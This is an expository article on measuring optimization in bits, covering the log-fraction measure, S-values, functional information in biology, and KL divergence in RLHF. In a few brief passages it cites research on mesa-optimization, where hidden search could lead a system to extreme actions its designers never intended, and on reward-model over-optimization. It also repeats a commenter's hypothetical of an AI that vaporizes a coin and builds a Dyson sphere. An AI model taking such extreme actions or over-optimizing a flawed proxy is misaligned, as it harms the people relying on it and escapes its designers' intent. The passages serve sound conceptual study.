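# Measuring optimization power in bits relative to a base distribution

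## What is being counted when a search is measured in bits?

A search is any process that goes through possible answers, plans or designs and picks one because it scores well. Researchers measure its optimization power by comparing the result with what would probably have happened without the search. They express this comparison in bits, information theory's unit of surprise. In principle, this lets them measure a search for a chess move and a search for a good answer to a question on the same scale.

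Suppose a process has eight possible outcomes, equally likely when nothing interferes. Someone ranks them from worst to best, and a search reaches the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so a random draw does at least as well one time in four. Halving 1 twice gives one in four, so the result is worth 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that compares several proposals, introduces the subject with this example. The measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

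What the number counts, then, is halvings of probability. Nothing in it depends on how long the search ran. The same arithmetic gives a value for each of the eight outcomes:

| Outcome reached | Chance that a random draw does at least as well | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
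| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 | 0 |

A bit is a halving of probability. A nat is a reduction in probability by a factor of *e* (about 2.718), which equals about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning papers tend to use nats because their formulas use natural logarithms.

In the table, moving from second best to best adds a full bit, while moving from worst to second worst adds less than a fifth of a bit. A single random draw, with no search, scores about 1.09 bits on average. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, makes a similar point about the middle of the ranking, where an outcome scores one bit even though half of all random draws do at least as well. A small positive score is therefore poor evidence that a search took place.

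### The vocabulary

An *outcome* is whatever the process ends in, such as the position of a space probe, the state of a puzzle, or the text of an answer. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best. It must rank every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed, and it must be consistent, so that if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. It doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of the eight outcomes scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the third.

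Altair avoids the word "preference" because it suggests a mind that holds the ranking. One example in the draft is a crater on a foggy planet. Probes that land anywhere on its slopes roll to the bottom, and an observer can describe this as movement up an ordering in which lower ground ranks higher, though no one involved wants the probes there.

The *base distribution* is the probabilities that outcomes or outputs would have without the search being measured. In the opening case, it gives each outcome a probability of one eighth. The probabilities can also be uneven. If the undisturbed process landed on one of the top two outcomes half the time, reaching the second best would count as 1 bit instead of 2. Altair describes the base distribution as the probability that the optimization pushes against, and concedes that there is not always one objectively correct choice.

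A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action or answer in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A base distribution that describes how a system acts or answers is called a *base policy*. A typical example is a language model before anyone has trained it further or filtered its replies.

The last element is the *evaluator*, which is whatever scores the candidates during a search. It may be a person, a value network that estimates the chance of winning from a board position, or a reward model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. People can check carefully whether an answer is helpful or accurate, but this is slow and expensive, so OpenAI trains a second model to predict their judgments and uses it to score candidates in the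 search.

A search's evaluator may rank outcomes differently from the way an observer would. Suppose a search picks the outcome that its evaluator scores highest of the eight, and a person would have placed that outcome sixth. The search achieved 3 bits by the evaluator's ranking and 0.42 bits by the person's. Both figures are correct, so a figure in bits is incomplete without the ranking it is based on.

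### Why a logarithm

Yudkowsky takes the logarithm of the fraction, rather than reporting the fraction itself, because the fractions of interest become absurdly small. One in a trillion is about 40 bits, and a person shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Each additional bit halves the remaining target, anywhere on the scale.

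The second reason is that the bits from independent achievements add. Suppose two independent processes each have eight equally likely outcomes, and a search reaches the second-best outcome in both. Of the 64 possible pairs, 4 are at least as good on both counts. The chance of drawing one of them at random is 1 in 16, so the pair is worth 4 bits, the sum of 2 bits from each process.

The addition works only under that reading of "as good". If pairs are ranked by the sum of their two places instead, a best outcome paired with a third-best one ties with two second-best ones. Six pairs then count as at least as good, instead of four, and the same result drops to 3.42 bits. Altair's coin example works similarly, where three heads in three flips are worth 3 bits but two heads are worth only 1, because half of all sequences contain at least two heads.

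Adding bits also has an odd consequence, which a reader pointed out in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*. A robot that always brings an eight-state puzzle into its single best state earns 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle a second time, the total is 6 bits, although the robot is no stronger. The reader proposed keeping the original measure for what a system did on one occasion, and measuring the system's power by the expected value over the results it tends to produce. Discussions of how strong a search is often confuse the two.

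### Three measures in the same unit

Three quantities in current use are measured in bits. The *log-fraction measure* is minus the logarithm of the probability, under the base distribution, of doing at least as well as the outcome reached, which is the calculation in the table. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a new policy from a base policy is the average log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, taken over samples from the new policy. The third quantity is roughly log *n* nats and applies to *best-of-n selection*, which means drawing *n* independent samples from a base policy and keeping the one that scores highest.

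A figure in bits can describe an outcome, a change in a policy, or a procedure, so it is risky to compare different kinds of figures merely because they are all in bits.

### Searching from outside and from inside

In many systems the search runs outside the model, where people can observe it. The clearest example is best-of-n selection, which *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes as drawing the samples, ranking them and returning the best. OpenAI used this method with WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. The best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says may be partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

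A more elaborate outside search guides the model through a tree of possibilities. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on game records and controlled by a program that repeatedly explores promising lines of play and updates its estimate of each move. The combination reached Grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, all of which the program can log.

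*Internal search* is a process in which a system generates candidates, evaluates them and selects among them before it acts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the idea central to one part of AI safety research. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented within the system. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it and the cap itself runs none.

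Schultz and colleagues also use the phrase "internal search" for a model that writes out a search tree as text within a single call and then outputs a move. That search needs no outside controller, but a reader can still count the candidates in the text. Candidates are hard to count when the search takes place in a network's numerical activations, between the input and the first word of output.

One reason to measure such a network's search in bits is that Hubinger and colleagues' yes-or-no definition covers both a system that picks the better of two equally likely plans and a system that picks the best of a million. The first selection is worth 1 bit and the second about 20. Hubinger's argument for worrying about internal search, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, also depends on quantity. He argues that once a model searches a large space, a large amount of selection goes into satisfying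 whatever criterion it uses, so the content of that criterion starts to matter a great deal. The concern in the 2019 paper is that strong unintended search could lead a system to take extreme actions that its designers never considered.

Results from outside search support the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) starts from the observation that a reward model is an imperfect proxy, and that optimizing its score too far can lower true performance. A little search against a flawed evaluator may help where a lot does harm, so we can't predict which will happen from knowing only that a search is going on.

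Whether a system is searching may also have no clear yes-or-no answer. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) treats search and rules of thumb as the ends of a continuum. Even a thermostat can loosely be said to search over two options, "up" and "down", which caps it at 1 bit if both are equally likely beforehand. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks probably use heuristics that only approximate parts of an optimization procedure. If that is right, a detector built to find textbook search would miss these heuristics and so fail to measure how much they optimize.

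Researchers already measure the extent of search in other units, such as depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the search trees in language models' written reasoning about a board game and compares their depth, the number of alternating moves that a player looks ahead. Earlier work on the same game inferred that people search 4 to 6 moves deep, and the models searched considerably less deeply. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that search through a graph. With *k* layers, their look-ahead horizon is 1 + 2^(*k*−3), which gives 9 at six layers and 17 at seven. Depth suits board games and graphs, but it has no obvious counterpart when the candidates are drafts of an essay, which makes a common unit such as the bit attractive.

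### Three ingredients

The common unit has a price, because someone must supply what goes into it. A measure of search may need up to three things:

- a base distribution, to say what would have happened without the search;
- a ranking of outcomes, either the observer's or the evaluator's;
- a description of how the candidates were generated: how many there were, what produced them, and whether they were independent of one another.

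The log-fraction measure is calculated from the base distribution and the ranking. KL divergence uses the base distribution and the new one but no ranking, so it can be large for a policy that has changed without improving. The best-of-n figure depends mainly on the selection procedure, since it assumes that the candidates were *n* independent draws from the base policy and that an evaluator picked the top one.

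A programmed search has explicit options and an explicit score for ranking them. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls this situation fairly objective because one can compare the search's output with a randomly chosen option. A guided missile, by contrast, flies only one path, so the alternatives are counterfactual, and an observer may have to guess the goal from the flight.

*Searching for Search* (2022) assigns *N* bits of optimization to a process that finds one solution among 2^*N* candidates, and then examines where those bits come from. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and their concepts exclude most possible arrangements of the board before they consider any move. If the choice is measured against random arrangements, most of its bits could come from this exclusion, and only a few from the comparison of candidates that an observer would recognize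 as search.

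## What does the log-fraction measure capture?

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky first defines the log-fraction measure by counting, as in the eight-outcome example. With infinitely many outcomes, such as the possible landing points of a probe, the count becomes an integral.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a probability throughout, whether or not the outcomes are finite in number. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that a draw from the base distribution ranks at least as high as outcome *x*. Then

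bits(*x*) = −log₂ *F*(*x*)

Counting is the special case in which every outcome has the same base probability. In other cases, the counting and probability versions can differ widely. For example, if a door is locked on 999 days out of 1,000, someone who gets it open achieves 1 bit by counting, because open is one of two possible states, but about 10 bits by probability, because the door is open only one day in 1,000.

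### Surprise, and what it is evidence for

Yudkowsky also interprets the number as how surprised an observer would be by the result, on the hypothesis that no optimization process was present. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that a system would then become less of an optimizer the better one understood it, because a well-understood system surprises nobody. Another commenter replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer, so the observer can know that one is at work without changing the number of bits.

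Statisticians do the same calculation under another name. A *P-value* is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the hypothesis under test is true. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2019) recommends taking minus its base-2 logarithm, called the *S-value*. A P-value of 0.05 gives an S-value of 4.3 bits, which is slightly more surprising than four heads in four tosses of a fair coin. The log-fraction measure is the S-value for a test of the hypothesis that the result came from the base distribution.

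Rafi and Greenland stress that an S-value measures evidence against a hypothesis together with its background assumptions, and never measures support for anything. Similarly, a high score in bits may mean that a search took place or that the base distribution was wrong.

Yudkowsky also holds that the number can be used directly in Bayesian updating, so that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter under the post disputed this. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an optimizer by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of exactly this result if an optimizer is present, divided by its probability if none is. *F*(*x*) is a tail area, which combines the probability of the actual result with the probabilities of all the better ones that didn't happen, and it contains no information about what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer present were known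 in advance to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though only 1 in 1,024 draws from the base distribution does that well.

The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's claim might still work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, and it nearly does. If the base distribution is continuous and the optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, a result of *b* bits favours the optimizer by a likelihood ratio of about 2^*b*/69. Each extra bit in the score adds a full bit of evidence, as Yudkowsky wants, but the total evidence is always about 6.1 bits less than the score. A 10-bit result favours the optimizer by a factor of about 15, or 3.9 bits, and any result under about 6.1 bits is evidence against it.

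*Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, the companion to Greenland and Rafi's main 2020 article, gives a more general limit. If the P-value *p* is below about 0.37 and the alternatives are strongly restricted, the data can raise the odds against the tested hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/(−*e* · *p* · ln *p*). For *p* = 0.05 that is 2.46, so 4.3 bits of surprise yield at most 1.3 bits of evidence. For a 10-bit result, the maximum is about 54, or 5.8 bits. Without the restrictions, an alternative tailored to the result can always exceed this limit. Still, treating a score in bits as the strength of the evidence for an optimizer will usually overstate that evidence.

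### What an unoptimized draw scores

Many systems don't produce the same result every time. For these, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the expected number of bits over the results that the system produces:

average bits = Σ *q*(*x*) · (−log₂ *F*(*x*))

Here *q* is the distribution of results when the system acts, while *F* is still computed from the base distribution. If a robot leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state 60% of the time and in its second-best state 40% of the time, its average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 bits.

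An observer who doesn't know *q* can only estimate this figure from the runs they see. In an example from the reader of Yudkowsky's post who proposed the averaging, a robot's three runs score 2, 2 and 3 bits, for an average of 2.33. But the robot may reach the best state 99.99% of the time and have been unlucky in these runs, in which case its true average is almost exactly 3.

Even with no search, a single draw from a continuous base distribution scores 1 nat on average, or 1.443 bits. The draw has a 10% chance of landing in the top 10%, a 50% chance of landing in the top half, and so on, so *F* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score exceeds *t* nats when *F* is smaller than *e*^(−*t*), which happens with probability *e*^(−*t*). The mean of a quantity that can't be negative is the integral of these probabilities over all *t* from zero upwards, which here equals 1. Greenland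 and Rafi give the same average for the S-value of a true hypothesis and describe it as noise.

The average is lower when the outcomes are discrete. A fair coin with one preferred side gives 0.5 bits, eight equally likely outcomes give 1.09 bits, and a thousand give 1.436 bits.

The natural correction is to subtract the base distribution's own average score. The statistician I. J. Good did something similar for measures of surprise in the 1950s by subtracting 1 nat. Greenland and Rafi don't, because any surprise below 1 nat then becomes negative. That seems less of a problem for a search, where a negative score could just mean that the system did worse than chance. But the subtraction can also give a negative score to a system that beats the average rank. If a system always delivers the fourth best of eight outcomes, it scores 1 bit before the subtraction, while a random draw averages 1.09.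 Its corrected score is therefore about -0.09 bits, although fourth place is better than the average place of 4.5.

The baseline also accumulates when someone adds scores from independent problems. Greenland and Rafi called S-values additive in preprints of their article, but later withdrew the word for this reason. Suppose a system earns 2 bits on each of ten independent problems with continuous outcomes, for a total of 20 bits. The chance that random draws would do at least as well on every problem is about one in a million. But ten unoptimized draws, one per problem, score 14.4 bits in total on average. They reach a total of 20 or more about 12% of the time, which corresponds to only 3.1 bits of surprise.

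### What a ranking leaves out

*How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post, objects that bits measure how hard a solution would be to find at random, not how good it is. It gives the example of an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better, and concludes that such an AI "is not one to fear".

Commenters defended the measure by pointing out that some problems leave little room for improvement, however strong the optimizer. Suppose every solution to a problem has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of those, and a further hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The defence seems right, but it means that nobody can infer a result's value from its bits without knowing how value is distributed over the outcomes.

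The measure also doesn't depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. If the two settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the good one counts as 1 bit of optimization, the same as making a fair coin land tails.

For a single certain outcome, this loss is just the price of using a ranking. It does more damage once results are uncertain and someone has to average. Consider three outcomes that are equally likely under the base distribution, with utilities (numerical values) of 0, 3 and 4. The worst outcome scores 0 bits. The middle one scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good, and the best scores log₂ 3 = 1.58. Compare three ways of producing a result:

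| Policy | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| A random draw from the base distribution | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| An even gamble between worst and best | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. Subtracting the baseline doesn't fix this, because the reliable policy then gets a negative score and the gamble a positive one, even though the reliable policy has higher expected utility than a random draw and the gamble has lower.

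Averaging causes this. A ranking contains no distances between outcomes, but an average depends on them, and the logarithm bases them on rarity. In bits, the middle outcome lies 37% of the way from worst to best, whereas by utility it lies 75% of the way. Choosing a policy by its average bits therefore amounts to maximizing a utility function that nobody chose and that heavily favors the rarest good outcomes. If the middle outcome were worth only 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, the gamble would be the better policy by utility as well as by average bits.

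Yudkowsky's post includes a partial solution. Someone who knows the utilities as well as the ranking can score the plan instead of its outcome, by the fraction of possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. The reliable policy then outranks the gamble by construction. However, this method requires a base distribution over plans, which is larger and vaguer than one over outcomes.

Altair, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, accepts the loss and separates optimization from choice under uncertainty. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. A system that must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, has to put a number on how much better E is than D. Altair reserves the word "agent" for systems that need such numbers, and uses "optimization" only for the movement of a state up an ordering.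 Natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) can both do that without weighing gambles. Other commenters doubted this distinction, and it may not hold, but it does explain why a measure built on rankings works best for single outcomes and has problems with averages.

### Ties, and rankings chosen afterwards

Ties lower the score, because every outcome that ties with the result counts as at least as good. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes always scores 0 bits. If six of eight equally likely states tie for last place, each of the six scores 0, and the two better ones score 2 and 3. A random draw then averages 0.63 bits, compared with 1.09 if no states tied.

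If outcomes are graded only as acceptable or unacceptable, the maximum score is minus the logarithm of the probability of an acceptable outcome. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around a star) to power its checks that the coin is really gone.

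Counting only strictly better outcomes in *F*, and not ties, would be worse because the best outcome would then have *F* = 0 and an infinite score.

An observer can raise a score by breaking ties in the result's favour or, more generally, by choosing the ranking after seeing the result. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with 30 coin tosses that give a random-looking string. A mind that wanted exactly that string would have achieved 30 bits. The same is true of each of the roughly one billion possible strings, so every result looks highly optimized if the observer can put it at the top of the ranking afterwards.

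A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed scoring a system against all possible goals and keeping the goal with the highest score. The commenter also noted that there are far too many goals to try, and that the highest-scoring one would probably be making sure that the laws of physics hold, which every system achieves perfectly. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noticed a milder form of the same circularity in inferring a goal from how a system typically behaves and then measuring the system against that goal.

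Yudkowsky replies with a rule that he compares to the minimum message length version of Occam's razor. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes bits, so the description is worth having only if it shortens the account of everything observed by more than its own length. Naming the target string of 30 tosses takes 30 bits and saves 30, but claiming that a mind exists takes extra bits, so the account gets longer overall. If the next 30 tosses produce the same string, the description saves another 30 bits without needing any more, and it starts to shorten the account overall.

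The rule can also handle a shortlist of goals. Suppose an observer scores a result under each of 1,000 candidate rankings and reports the highest score, 12 bits. Under any one ranking, a random draw scores that high once in 4,096 draws. The chance that it does so under at least one of the thousand can be as high as 24%. Specifying one ranking out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and subtracting these from the 12 leaves about 2.

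Better predictions are still not enough to justify talk of optimization, because a description without a goal may work just as well. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, saying it wants to adds nothing. He thinks talk of optimization is more useful than a mechanical explanation when observers can't predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final result, even after a disturbance. One commenter gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a maze. It is easier to predict that the program will reach the exit than which way it will turn at a given junction.

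This reply works for repeated or continuing behaviour, where later observations can justify the added complexity of an inferred goal. It helps little with a single result, where the ranking has to come from something other than the result itself.

### The same formula in biology

Biologists arrived at the formula independently, and they usually fix the ranking in advance. The biochemist Jack Szostak introduced *functional information* in 2003. *Living is information processing* (2012) describes it as the probability, expressed in bits, that a randomly picked sequence yields a molecule whose function exceeds a chosen level. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, write it as *I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*), where *F*(*E*) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a function to at least degree *E*. The degree of function serves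 as the preference ordering, and the base distribution gives every sequence the same probability.

Researchers know the fraction exactly for eight-instruction programs in Avida, a digital-life platform where short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such programs. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, report that exactly 914 of them can copy themselves and found a growing population. That is one in 228 million, so each of the 914 has about 27.8 bits of functional information. Because the function here is yes-or-no, a program that only just sustains its colony scores the same as the best.

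These bits are a property of the programs and don't imply that anything searched for them. C G and Adami found the 914 replicators by testing every possible program, and a program typed at random that happened to replicate would have the same 27.8 bits.

A measurement from biology also bears on the complaint about quality. In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) compared eleven RNA structures that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. They found that a structure that binds ten times more tightly takes about 10 more bits to specify, which makes it roughly a thousand times rarer among random sequences. A ranking doesn't show how much quality changes with rarity, so they had to establish this relationship by experiment, and they did so for only one function.

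Such a rate need not be steady. Hazen and colleagues generated ten million random Avida programs of 300 instructions each and counted how often each one carried out a certain logical operation. Rarity rose smoothly with the count over most of the range, but it jumped in some places, notably between 48 and 49 executions and between 58 and 59. The jumps recurred when they repeated the experiment. They attribute them to separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum count, so that exceeding one family's maximum requires a program from a rarer family.

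Biologists protect themselves from the after-the-fact problem by fixing the function in advance. In a typical RNA experiment, they coat a test tube with the target molecule and then see which sequences stick to it. Fixing the function gives less protection when the function is broader. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) extends functional information to evolving systems in general and allows a function as broad as stability relative to other states, including a sand dune's ability to withstand disturbance. Anything that has lasted long enough for someone to study it will tend to score well on stability.

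The log-fraction is also hard to compute in practice. Hazen and colleagues point out that a rigorous figure requires knowing every possible configuration and its degree of function. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) similarly notes that accurate estimates need large collections of functional sequences. Even in Avida, each added instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by 26, so C G and Adami had to test 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions.

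## What does KL divergence from a base policy capture?

The log-fraction measure scores a result. KL divergence scores a change in how a system behaves, by comparing two sets of probabilities over the same outputs. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the base policy gives to output *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the new policy gives to it. Then

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · log₂(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

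This formula gives bits, and natural logarithms give nats.

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time, and after further training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. "Yes" is now 1.8 times as likely as before, a log ratio of 0.85 bits. "No" is a fifth as likely, a log ratio of −2.32 bits. The KL divergence weights each log ratio by how often the new policy gives that answer, so it is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits.

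A single output can contribute a negative term, as "no" does here, but the total is never negative. It is zero only if the two policies are identical. KL therefore needs no baseline subtracted, unlike the log-fraction measure.

Unlike the log-fraction, KL is also directly connected to evidence, because *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is a likelihood ratio. If an observer doesn't know which policy is running, each answer from the new policy provides an average of 0.53 bits of evidence for it. Ten independent answers provide about 5.3 bits, enough to shift the odds by a factor of about 40.

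### Why the order matters

Reversing the arguments gives a different number, because the average then runs over the base policy's outputs. With a base policy that answers "yes" half the time, the two directions compare as follows:

| Chance of "yes" under the new policy | KL(new ‖ base), bits | KL(base ‖ new), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 2.33 |
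| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

The last row is easiest to understand as a problem of telling the policies apart. If the new policy always answers "yes", an observer who sees seven "yes" answers in a row has 7 bits of evidence for it. They still can't be certain, because the base policy produces such a run one time in 128. But a single "no" would prove that the base policy is running.

A search usually rules out some options that the base policy might pick, which makes KL(base ‖ new) infinite. KL(new ‖ base) stays finite in those cases, but becomes infinite if the new policy can produce something to which the base gave zero probability. This rarely happens with language models, which normally give every possible text a nonzero probability, but it can happen if someone sets the base model's probabilities for unlikely words to zero.

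When the number of outputs is finite, KL(new ‖ base) also has a maximum, which is minus the logarithm of the rarest output's base probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* with a case that has two equally likely outputs. The KL never exceeds 1 bit, however many samples a search draws before it keeps the better output.

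### Restricting the base to a subset

One simple way to change a policy is to filter it. Someone draws outputs from the base policy, discards any that fall outside an acceptable set *S*, and returns the first one inside. If the base policy lands in *S* with probability *P*(*S*), the filter makes every output in *S* more likely by the same factor, 1/*P*(*S*). The log ratio is then the same for everything that the new policy can produce, so the average equals that constant:

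KL = −log₂ *P*(*S*)

OpenAI uses this identity to illustrate why KL can measure how much optimization has taken place. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes such a filter for a dialogue system that must never curse. If 5% of the base policy's replies contain a curse, removing those replies takes only 0.07 bits. A filter that passes one reply in a thousand takes about 10 bits.

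When *S* is the set of outcomes at least as good as some outcome *x*, this formula equals the log-fraction of *x*. For example, if there are eight equally likely outcomes, redrawing until the result is one of the best two gives a KL of 2 bits, which is also the log-fraction of the second-best outcome.

The KL equals the log-fraction at the cutoff, but the policy's average log-fraction is higher. Half of its results are the best outcome, worth 3 bits, and the other half are worth 2 bits, so the average is 2.5. With a continuous ranking, the average exceeds the KL by exactly 1 nat, because the filter still draws at random from the acceptable set.

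A filter also has the lowest KL of any policy that guarantees a result in *S*, because it keeps the relative probabilities inside *S* unchanged. A policy that always returns the second-best outcome gives the same guarantee but has a KL of 3 bits, one more than the filter, because it also excludes the best outcome, even though the guarantee doesn't require that.

### From tokens to whole texts

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the *chain rule*:

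KL of the whole text = Σ (average KL of the next token, given the text so far)

The sum runs over the positions in the text, and the average runs over the beginnings that the new policy writes.

Small changes to each token's distribution add up over a text. If each token contributes 0.1 bits of KL, a 200-token text has a KL of 20 bits, about the same as a filter that accepts one text in a million. Per-token and per-text figures can differ by a factor of several hundred, so a KL value means little without a stated unit of text.

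A change can also be concentrated in a single token. Suppose a model begins 10% of its replies with "Yes", and training makes it begin all of them that way but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is 3.3 bits, all from the first token. The rest of the reply may be completely different from what the base model would have written, but it adds nothing to the KL because both policies assign the same probabilities to what follows "Yes".

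The same rule makes KL add exactly across independent problems, with no baseline to accumulate. Beirami and colleagues also average the KL over prompts, which can hide large differences from one prompt to another. A policy that diverges from the base policy by 10 bits on one prompt in ten, and matches it on the rest, has the same average as a policy that diverges by 1 bit on every prompt.

### The cheapest way to raise expected reward

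Now suppose that each output has a numerical reward *r*(*x*), and someone wants a higher average reward with as little change to the base policy as possible. They can look for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here KL is in nats, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

*t*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

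*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula to get *r*(*x*) = β · (ln *t*(*x*) − ln *p*(*x*) + ln *Z*), and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The terms in ln *p*(*x*) cancel, which leaves

average reward − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = β · ln *Z* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *t*)

The term β · ln *Z* is the same for every policy, and KL(*q* ‖ *t*) is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum when *q* equals *t*. It follows that no policy with the same average reward as *t* has a smaller KL divergence from the base policy, because such a policy would score higher on the objective than *t*.

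The difference in KL can be large. In the earlier example of three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, always picking the middle one gives an expected utility of 3 and a KL of 1.58 bits. Reweighting with β = 3.64 gives the outcomes probabilities of 16%, 36% and 48%, which also yields an expected utility of 3 but a KL of only 0.12 bits. However, the reweighted policy still produces the worst outcome about one time in six, so the policy with the lowest KL for a given expected utility may be a poor choice for someone who needs reliability.

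*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, uses this objective. Developers train the language model to give replies that score higher on a reward model, which was trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The penalty lowers each reply's score by β · ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)), so it grows as the reply's probability rises further above its base probability.

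Korbak and colleagues explain that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier work that found less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarization and story generation, among other tasks. They interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian inference, in which the base policy is the prior and exp(*r*(*x*)/β) is the evidence.

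*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same equation to compare training methods. For a fixed β, the penalized reward differs from KL(*q* ‖ *t*) only by a scale factor and a constant, so it can summarize in one number how well a method trades reward against KL. Another way to control the change is to stop training when the KL reaches a set limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with this approach.

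The formula also limits how much a policy can raise the average reward at a given KL. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the base policy, reweighting moves the whole distribution upwards without changing its width. Raising the average by *k* standard deviations requires *k*²/2 nats, so one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, two take 2 and three take 4.5. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the same limit applies whenever extreme rewards are no more common under the base policy than under a normal distribution. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, and the gain per nat can be higher only if the base policy produces extreme rewards more often.

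### Change without improvement

Rewards and rankings can guide the choice of a new policy, but KL itself contains neither. It counts every change in probability, whether anyone wanted the change or not. The eight equally likely outcomes show how far this can separate it from the log-fraction measure:

| Policy | KL from base, bits | Average log-fraction, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the base | 0 | 1.09 |
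| Best or second best, equally often | 2 | 2.50 |
| Worst or second worst, equally often | 2 | 0.10 |
| Always the best | 3 | 3.00 |
| Always the second best | 3 | 2.00 |
| Always the worst | 3 | 0 |

Sending every result to the bottom of the ranking changes the policy as much as sending every result to the top.

With text, the KL can be much larger even when the model has optimized nothing useful. Suppose a fault makes a model answer every prompt with the same arbitrary string of 20 tokens, and the base policy gives each token in turn a probability of 1 in 50,000. Each token adds 15.6 bits, so the KL is 312 bits, although the string answers nobody's question. A filter would have to discard about 10⁹⁴ texts for each one it accepted to reach the same KL.

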